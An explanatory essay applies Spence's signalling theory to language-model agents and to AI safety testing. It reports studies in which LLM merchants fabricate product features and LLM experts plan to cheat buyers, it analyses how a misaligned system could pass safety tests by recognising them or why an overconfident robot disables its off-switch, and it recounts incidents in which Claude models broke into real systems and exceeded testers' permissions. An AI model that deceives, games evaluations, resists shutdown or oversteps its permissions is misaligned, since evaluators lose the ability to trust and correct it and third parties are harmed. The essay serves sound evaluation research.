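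Owners can also replace the model behind an advertisement without telling anyone, so a good record may belong to a model that is no longer in use. Mittal proposes that old evidence expire whenever the model changes.

### An illustration with a forfeitable bond

A deposit that an agent gets back only if it succeeds at a job can signal ability, as education does in Spence's model. In an invented example, being hired is worth 10 to an agent, a capable agent fails 5 per cent of jobs, and an incapable one fails 50 per cent. Clients hire only agents that post a deposit of *F*.

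- An incapable agent expects to lose 0.5*F*. It stays out if this is more than 10, which means *F* > 20.
- A capable agent expects to lose 0.05*F*. It takes part if this is less than 10, which means *F* < 200.

Any bond between 20 and 200 separates the types. With a bond of 40, a capable agent gains 8 on average and an incapable one would lose 10. The smallest separating bond is just above 20 and costs a capable agent about 1, a tenth of what it gains by being hired. In Spence's example, the able lose at least half their gain because their cost advantage is two to one rather than ten to one.

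Claiming competence is free, so competent and incompetent agents both do it. A non-refundable listing fee doesn't separate them either, because both types earn 10 before the fee. Both will therefore pay a fee of 5, and neither will pay a fee above 10. The bond works because its cost depends on whether the agent fails, much as a penalty for cheating can keep an animal's signal honest.

The range shrinks if clients wrongly reject good work. If they reject 10 per cent of successful jobs, a capable agent loses its bond 14.5 per cent of the time and an incapable one 55 per cent, so the bond has to be between about 18 and 69. A client who could keep the forfeited money would also have a reason to reject good work, so someone else would need to decide what counts as failure.

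A suitable bond does not guarantee separation. Suppose that nine in ten agents are capable and that clients give agents without a bond work worth 9 to each. A capable agent that posted a bond of 40 would keep only 8, so it would rather stay in the pool of agents without one. Mittal argues that the intuitive criterion rules out this kind of pooling, which is true if agents can choose the size of their bond. A bond of 4 would leave a capable agent with 9.8 and an incapable one with 8, so only the capable would want to post it. But Mittal's model has a single credential that an agent either has or lacks. If 40 is the only bond available, no capable agent gains by posting it, and the criterion does not rule out pooling.

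The illustration also assumes that agents know their own type. An incapable agent that expected to fail only 5 per cent of the time would post a bond of 40. It would then lose an average of 10 per job, and its owner would eventually have to withdraw the agent. Mittal regards misjudging their own type as the typical failure of language-model agents, which may describe themselves confidently but wrongly.

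### Penalties for false product listings

Companies can also use language models to write advertisements. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether penalties would keep these models honest. Four models acted as merchants selling products from real catalogues. Each merchant saw some of its product's true features, along with its rivals' listings, and wrote its own listing.

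The merchants had instructions to be honest, but under competitive pressure 63 to 80 per cent of the features they added had no support in the product's record. Rewording the instructions did not reliably help. When the same four models acted as buyers and chose between an honest listing and one with a single invented feature, each chose the one with the invented feature at least 80 per cent of the time.

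The platform in the experiment cannot check the claims. It sees only complaints, some of which come from satisfied buyers by mistake. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that reduces a merchant's reputation by

*k*(1 + 3.6*r*) × (complaint rate − 0.075)

whenever the complaint rate is above 7.5 per cent. Here *r* is the merchant's reputation, between 0 and 1, and *k* sets the overall severity. The penalty is harsher for merchants with a good reputation because buyers are less likely to question what they say. Honest merchants rarely reach the 7.5 per cent threshold, and they kept all their sales. Under a strong penalty without such a threshold, they kept 91 per cent.

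This kind of penalty should encourage honesty, since false claims lead to complaints and true ones mostly do not. Yet the penalty alone barely changed what the merchants wrote, and it protected buyers mainly by reducing the sales of merchants who kept lying. Fabrication dropped when Yang and colleagues added a short note after each fall in reputation, instructing the merchant to reconsider what might have caused it. When the note stayed in view for the rest of the run, the fabrication rate was about 60 percentage points lower for the two models that had lied most, and 17 and 34 points lower for the other two.

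Yang and colleagues describe the result as honesty out of self-interest, because merchants who could lie without losing reputation kept lying. A general note with the same timing had no effect, so the interruption alone does not explain the change. But merchants whose reputation was not at risk never received the specific note, and Yang and colleagues also report that a version shown in every round made merchants honest even when lying did not harm their reputation. The wording may therefore matter more than the lost sales. Explaining the link between lying, reputation and sales in the prompt left fabrication near 50 per cent, although such an explanation would be enough for a less able worker in Spence's model to decide against studying.

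### A labour market with hidden ability

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a freelance platform where language-model agents compete for work. The main comparison put eight models in a market that lasted 100 rounds, with 16 jobs per round. In each round, an agent either bid for jobs or improved one of its skills by training.

Clients see an agent's reputation but not its skill. A fixed formula ranks the bids, apart from some random variation, by

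reputation^0.6 × (budget ÷ price)^0.4.

If one agent has a reputation of 0.8 and asks for the full budget, a rival with a reputation of 0.6 has to bid about 65 per cent of the budget to match it.

Training resembles education in Spence's model in that it costs an agent a round of income and can improve its reputation. But training also makes the agent better at the job, and the platform publishes a test score afterwards, whether good or bad. Agents can also be tested after failing to win a job. Clients therefore learn about an agent's ability directly from the score and do not have to infer it from the decision to train.

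The agents don't know their own skill either. They have to work it out from their results, so they have no private information about it to signal. Prompting them to assess their skill seems to have helped. In a test of eight versions of the prompt, agents told to compare their reputation with their real competitiveness averaged 14.8 per cent of the market, and the others averaged 10.2 per cent.

Price often mattered more than reputation. The open model GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the same average reputation. GPT-OSS won jobs at an average of 55 per cent of the budget and took 15 per cent of the market, while Gemini won jobs at 73 per cent and took 11 per cent of the market. Gemini had also spent 13 per cent of its rounds training, compared with 3 per cent for GPT-OSS.

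Chiu and colleagues also tried paying agents according to the quality of their work instead of paying a flat fee. As with a bond, an incapable agent earns less from the same job. Paying for quality roughly doubled the average benefit to clients, from 0.31 to 0.66 on the paper's scale, and agents tended to train more.

### Prices that could show an expert's intentions

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated markets in which experts know what buyers need but buyers may never find out whether an expensive service was necessary, as with car repairs. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played four experts and four buyers. Each buyer has a small or a big problem with equal probability, and solving it is worth 10. A small treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while a big one costs 6 and solves both kinds. Buyers who stay out of the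 market get 1.6.

In one version, buyers can verify which treatment they received, so the expert has to charge the listed price. A careful buyer can then predict what a selfish expert will do. At prices of 4 and 7, the expert earns 2 on a small treatment and 1 on a big one, so it will always choose the small one. At 5 and 9, it earns 3 either way, so it gains nothing by choosing the wrong treatment. In theory, competition should lead experts to charge 3 and 7, which leaves a profit of 1 on either treatment.

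These prices change the expert's incentives instead of revealing a type, so they are not quite a signal in Spence's sense. But buyers still have to infer from an expert's choice what it will do next, and the language models did this badly. In one-round markets, the two groups of experts without instructions to care about buyers behaved as follows, with prices given as averages.

| Instruction to the expert | Prices | Profit on each treatment | Buyer's expected payoff if a selfish expert is honest when indifferent | Buyers who came |
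|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Maximise own payoff | 5 and 9 | 3 and 3 | 3 | None |
| None | 4 and 7 | 2 and 1 | 1 | All |

Buyers avoided the experts whose prices removed the incentive to cheat and chose those whose prices rewarded cheating. They seem to have looked at how low the prices were rather than how the prices would affect the expert's behaviour. Avoiding the first group was still sensible, because those experts also planned widespread cheating. When honesty and cheating are equally profitable, an expert gains nothing by cheating but has no added reason to be honest, and the theory assumes that an indifferent expert will be honest.

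With more rounds, prices fell and more buyers entered the market, but experts kept cheating. When buyers could verify which treatment they received but could not recognise an expert from one round to the next, GPT-5.1 experts without a stated goal planned to give the small treatment to every buyer with a big problem. In an earlier experiment with people, the rate was 53 per cent. Verification made the markets of agents without a stated goal less efficient, although it improved the human markets.

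Telling experts to care about fairness or about everyone's total payoff nearly stopped them from giving buyers too little treatment. A buyer who could recognise such an expert would gain a great deal. The study does not test whether fair experts can prove they are fair, because all four experts in each condition received the same instruction.

### Which studies test a costly signal

The studies differ in what is hidden, whether the sender knows it and what makes a misleading signal costly.

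| Study | Hidden fact | Sender knows it? | Cost of misleading others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowe and colleagues | The sender's next move | Yes | None |
| Lorè and colleagues | The sender's next move | Yes | None |
| Mittal | Reliability | Yes, in the model | Tests, penalties and lost reputation |
| Yang and colleagues | A product's true features | In part | Lost reputation after complaints |
| Chiu and colleagues | Skill | No | Not applicable, as test scores are public |
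| Erlei and Meub | The treatment a buyer needs | Yes | Lost custom, if buyers can recognise the expert |

Lowe et al. and Lorè et al. test only cheap talk. Mittal analyses a costly signal of type, but only in theory. Yang et al. come closest to testing one with language models, but their merchants make claims for free and pay later if buyers complain. None of these experiments offers capable and incapable language-model agents a signal that costs the incapable ones more, as the bond would.

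### Whether a language model can play the receiver

A signal with the right costs still fails if the receiver cannot interpret it or does not act on the interpretation. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for both problems in three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played repeated two-choice games, a form of poker, and The Chameleon, a party game in which one player tries to hide that he does not know a secret word.

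Sobotka and colleagues asked the models about hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, and also trained simple statistical tools to predict the same facts from the models' internal activity. They call these predictions the model's *internal beliefs*. In four of five tests, the internal beliefs were more accurate than the model's own answers. If such a model played the employer, its internal activity might therefore contain useful information about an applicant even when its stated estimate was poor.

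The models also became worse at revising their beliefs as a game went on. In the two-choice games, the match between their internal belief changes and Bayes' rule fell to less than half its initial level by the tenth round, and the changes became too small. In the earlier example, where able applicants are four times as likely as less able ones to hold a certificate, Bayes' rule raises the probability that a certificate holder is able from 0.4 to 0.73. An employer that multiplied the odds by two instead of four would reach only 0.57 and offer about $31.40 an hour instead of $34.50. If employers react this weakly, fewer applicants will find the certificate worth getting.

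The models also had difficulty acting on their beliefs. In the two-choice games, a model would have earned more by playing the best response to its internal beliefs about 95 per cent of the time. Llama's choices achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over choosing at random, although its internal beliefs contained enough information to achieve nearly all of it. Putting the models' internal beliefs into the prompt changed their choices but did not consistently raise their payoffs.

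None of these games is Spence's, and in the two-choice games the opponent followed a fixed strategy instead of choosing signals to impress the model. The prompt for those games also asked only for the letter of the chosen action, so stronger models that reason at length may do better. However, written reasoning does not guarantee better choices. Erlei and Meub's buyers answered questions about the rules correctly and had instructions to plan ahead, but they still chose experts by price.

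## Testing an AI system whose aims are hidden, 2025–2026

Like the employer in Spence's model, a developer who has trained a new AI system cannot see its type. The system may be *aligned*, pursuing the aims its developer intended, or *misaligned*, pursuing other aims it acquired in training. The system is the sender, its signal is good behaviour in safety tests, and the receiver is an evaluator who decides whether to trust the system with real work.

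Saying that a system has aims, or that it values being trusted, is shorthand. As Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, the argument only requires the system to behave as if it did. They compare such a system to the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and lowered emissions during them. The cars had no intentions, but their test results were still misleading.

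An aligned system gives up almost nothing by behaving well in tests, because it would behave well anyway. A misaligned system can behave well too, much as a weak firm can fight like a tough one, but it gives up whatever it could have gained by misbehaving. This is worthwhile if being trusted is worth more. Good behaviour therefore separates the types only if a misaligned system would gain more by misbehaving in tests than by being trusted.

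### An illustration with five tests and eleven

In this invented example, 80 per cent of systems are aligned, and the evaluator trusts any system that passes every test. A misaligned system forgoes a gain of 1 for each test it passes, and gains 10 if it is trusted.

With five tests, a misaligned system gives up 5 to gain 10, so it passes them all. Aligned systems pass too, and the probability that a system with a perfect record is aligned is

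0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8,

the same as before the tests. With eleven tests, a misaligned system would give up 11 to gain 10. It does better by misbehaving, so only aligned systems pass. At exactly ten tests it is indifferent.

The evaluator could also make five tests sufficient by offering less access. If the system's first job came with so little access that being trusted was worth only 4, a misaligned system would not give up 5 to get it. So a record that justifies trusting a system with a small job may not justify trusting it with a large one. If the large job is worth 100, separating the types takes more than a hundred tests.

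Suppose instead that the evaluator needs to be 90 per cent sure before trusting a system. If misaligned systems always passed the five tests, the evaluator would trust no system, so they would gain nothing by passing. If they never passed, the evaluator would trust every system with a perfect record, which would make passing worthwhile for them. In the resulting semi-separating equilibrium, misaligned systems pass four-ninths of the time, which raises the probability that a system with a perfect record is aligned to 0.9. The evaluator trusts half of the systems with perfect records, so a misaligned system expects to gain 5 from passing, the same amount it loses by passing.

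### What the illustration assumes

The most important assumption is that the system cannot tell tests from real use. Misbehaving in a test gains it nothing in the real world, so it gives something up by passing only if it thinks the task may be real. Suppose misbehaving in a real task would gain it 1. If it takes every task for real, it gives up 1 with each test it passes, as in the example. If it thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a task is real, it gives up only 0.1 per test, and separating the types takes more than a hundred tests. If it is certain that it is being tested, neither type gives up anything by behaving well. Passing is then no more informative than a job applicant's claim to have high ability, however many tests the evaluator adds.

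Eleven tests also separate the types only if the system plans ahead and knows from the start that there will be eleven. Suppose a misaligned system expects five tests and passes them, and the evaluator then adds six more. The cost of the first five is sunk, and the remaining six cost 6, less than the 10 that trust is worth, so the system passes those too. The evaluator has learned nothing from the eleven passes. In this respect the example is closer to screening than to Spence's model, because the evaluator has to announce the terms first.

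The example also assumes that the tests are accurate. If an aligned system failed each test by accident 1 per cent of the time, about a tenth of aligned systems would fail at least one of the eleven. An evaluator who excused a single failure to avoid rejecting them would also make it easier for misaligned systems to pass. Nobody knows how much a misaligned system values being trusted, since that depends on its aims, whereas an employer at least knows that applicants want the wage.

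### When a passed test is evidence

Kovařík and colleagues examine *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm. In their example, a developer initially gives a coding assistant a 50% chance of being misaligned, runs 1,000 tests on it and releases it only if it passes them all.

A simple safety case assumes that a misaligned system misbehaves at the same rate in every situation. If that rate were 1 per cent of tasks, the system would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing 1,000 tests, so a perfect record would be almost conclusive evidence against such misalignment. But this calculation assumes that the system does not change its behaviour when tested. An employer would make the same mistake by assuming that less able workers never study, whatever the wage.

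If the system does respond, the outcome depends on whether it can distinguish tests from real use. If it can, and cares only about real use, its test results provide no evidence of how it will behave after release. If it cannot, tests have a substantial chance of exposing a misaligned system. A misaligned system that passes has to behave the same way in both settings, so the good behaviour that got it through the tests continues in real use.

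This second benefit has no counterpart in Spence's market. A less able worker who passes as able still produces only 1 once hired. A misaligned system that must keep imitating an aligned one does much of what its developer wanted, even though the developer never learns its type.

Kovařík and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on models this simple. In the favourable case, enough tests can reduce the harm to almost nothing, but this may not hold in practice, because real systems may have some information about their situation and evaluators may not recognise all bad behaviour. They argue for a way of checking safety cases and do not estimate how often tests fail.

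### The off-switch game, in which the human sends the signal

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) reverse the roles, making a human the sender and a robot the receiver. The human's type consists of her preferences and her tendency to make mistakes. Her message is a set of choices between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot estimates her preferences from these choices, and its only goal is to satisfy them.

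The robot then considers something new, such as an untried recipe. It can go ahead, do nothing or defer to the human, who either allows the plan or switches the robot off. Benavoli and colleagues treat not deferring as disabling the off-switch.

In an invented example, the robot thinks the new recipe is equally likely to be 6 better or 4 worse for the human than the old one. Going ahead is worth 1 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Deferring to a human who never makes mistakes is worth 3, because she accepts the recipe only when it is better. If she chooses wrongly 20 per cent of the time, deferring is still worth 2. But if the robot is sure that the recipe is better, going ahead is worth 6 and deferring to the same human is worth only 4.8, so it does not defer.

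Benavoli and colleagues prove the general version. If the human never errs, the robot has no reason to disable the switch. If she sometimes errs, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences and her judgement is good enough. When communication lowers the robot's utility, a robot that is certain of her preferences never defers, even if she makes no mistakes, because asking her cannot change its decision. In 1,000 simulated cases, a robot that kept only a single best estimate of the human's preferences never deferred, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

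Cheap talk works in this game because both sides want the same thing, so the human generally has no reason to mislead the robot. The model assumes that the robot is aligned, so it cannot show how to detect a misaligned one. In the model, an aligned robot may still resist being switched off if it is overconfident, so an evaluator who sees a system resist cannot be sure that its aims are bad.

### Whether a model has a type to hide

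In Spence's model, each worker has a fixed level of ability, high or low, and knows which. A language model's aims may not be this stable. The merchants in the product-listing experiment became more honest after a short note in the prompt, which would be odd if each had a fixed type.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) allows for this possibility by separating *pervasive* misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour across many situations, from *context-dependent* misalignment, which would appear only in some. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that it has missed severe pervasive misalignment. For context-dependent misalignment, it makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low.

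If a model has no plan, tests can be more informative. A thousand independent tests without a failure would indicate, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model fails in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such tasks. That could still mean about 30 failures in 10,000 uses, and the estimate applies to real use only if the tests resemble it.

A system can come to look good in tests without planning to. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of weeds that evolved to resemble crops because farmers pulled up the ones that looked different. Developers who keep discarding or retraining systems that fail their tests may similarly favour systems that do well in tests.

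Recent incidents give some evidence about planning. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given the models access. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt at concealment.

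In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by design. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond what the testers had allowed, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor security and partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

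The incidents look more like reckless pursuit of the task at hand than an attempt to earn trust, which fits the objection that current models have no long-term plan. But they are weak evidence that no model has one, because a misaligned model that was trying to earn trust would have behaved well in these tests and caused no incident.

### Inspecting the system itself

An evaluator can examine an AI system's internal activity, whereas an employer cannot look inside a worker's head. Sobotka and colleagues often found that internal activity was more informative than a model's own answers. If it could reveal a system's aims, it would work like an index, a feature that the sender cannot change, and the evaluator would not have to rely on what the system gives up by behaving well.

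Even an unreliable inspection would help. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it raises an alarm for 60 per cent of misaligned systems and 5 per cent of aligned ones. If 80 per cent of systems are aligned, the probability that a system is aligned when there is no alarm is

(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.4) ≈ 0.90.

Five passed tests left this probability at 0.8.

Kovařík and colleagues reply that their concerns may apply to inspection too, since an advanced system might adapt to it. Training a system until inspection raises no alarms could also remove the warning without removing the problem. The apparent index would then have become a signal. They accept that inspection may be harder to mislead than a standard test, and consider its reliability on future systems an open question that researchers can settle only by developing and trying the methods.

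### How much confidence the evidence allows

Anthropic's *Risk Report* combines tests, monitoring and experience with earlier models. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in the previous edition. One of its main claims is that the models are probably not good at undermining oversight unnoticed. If that is right, the absence of bad signs is meaningful. But Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had raised this in March as its main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report.

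Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) later reviewed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

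This last doubt is the problem of pooling. A reassuring result is weak evidence of low risk if the same methods would also have produced it when the risk was higher.

The review was relatively light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Such a veto normally makes published reviews less informative, because readers don't see the ones a company blocked, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. The veto also gives readers less reason to doubt the criticisms, because Anthropic allowed them to appear.

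The reviewers think the risk is low mainly because of limits on what the models can do, which are little evidence of their type. This reason will weaken as models become more capable, even if they continue to pass the same tests.
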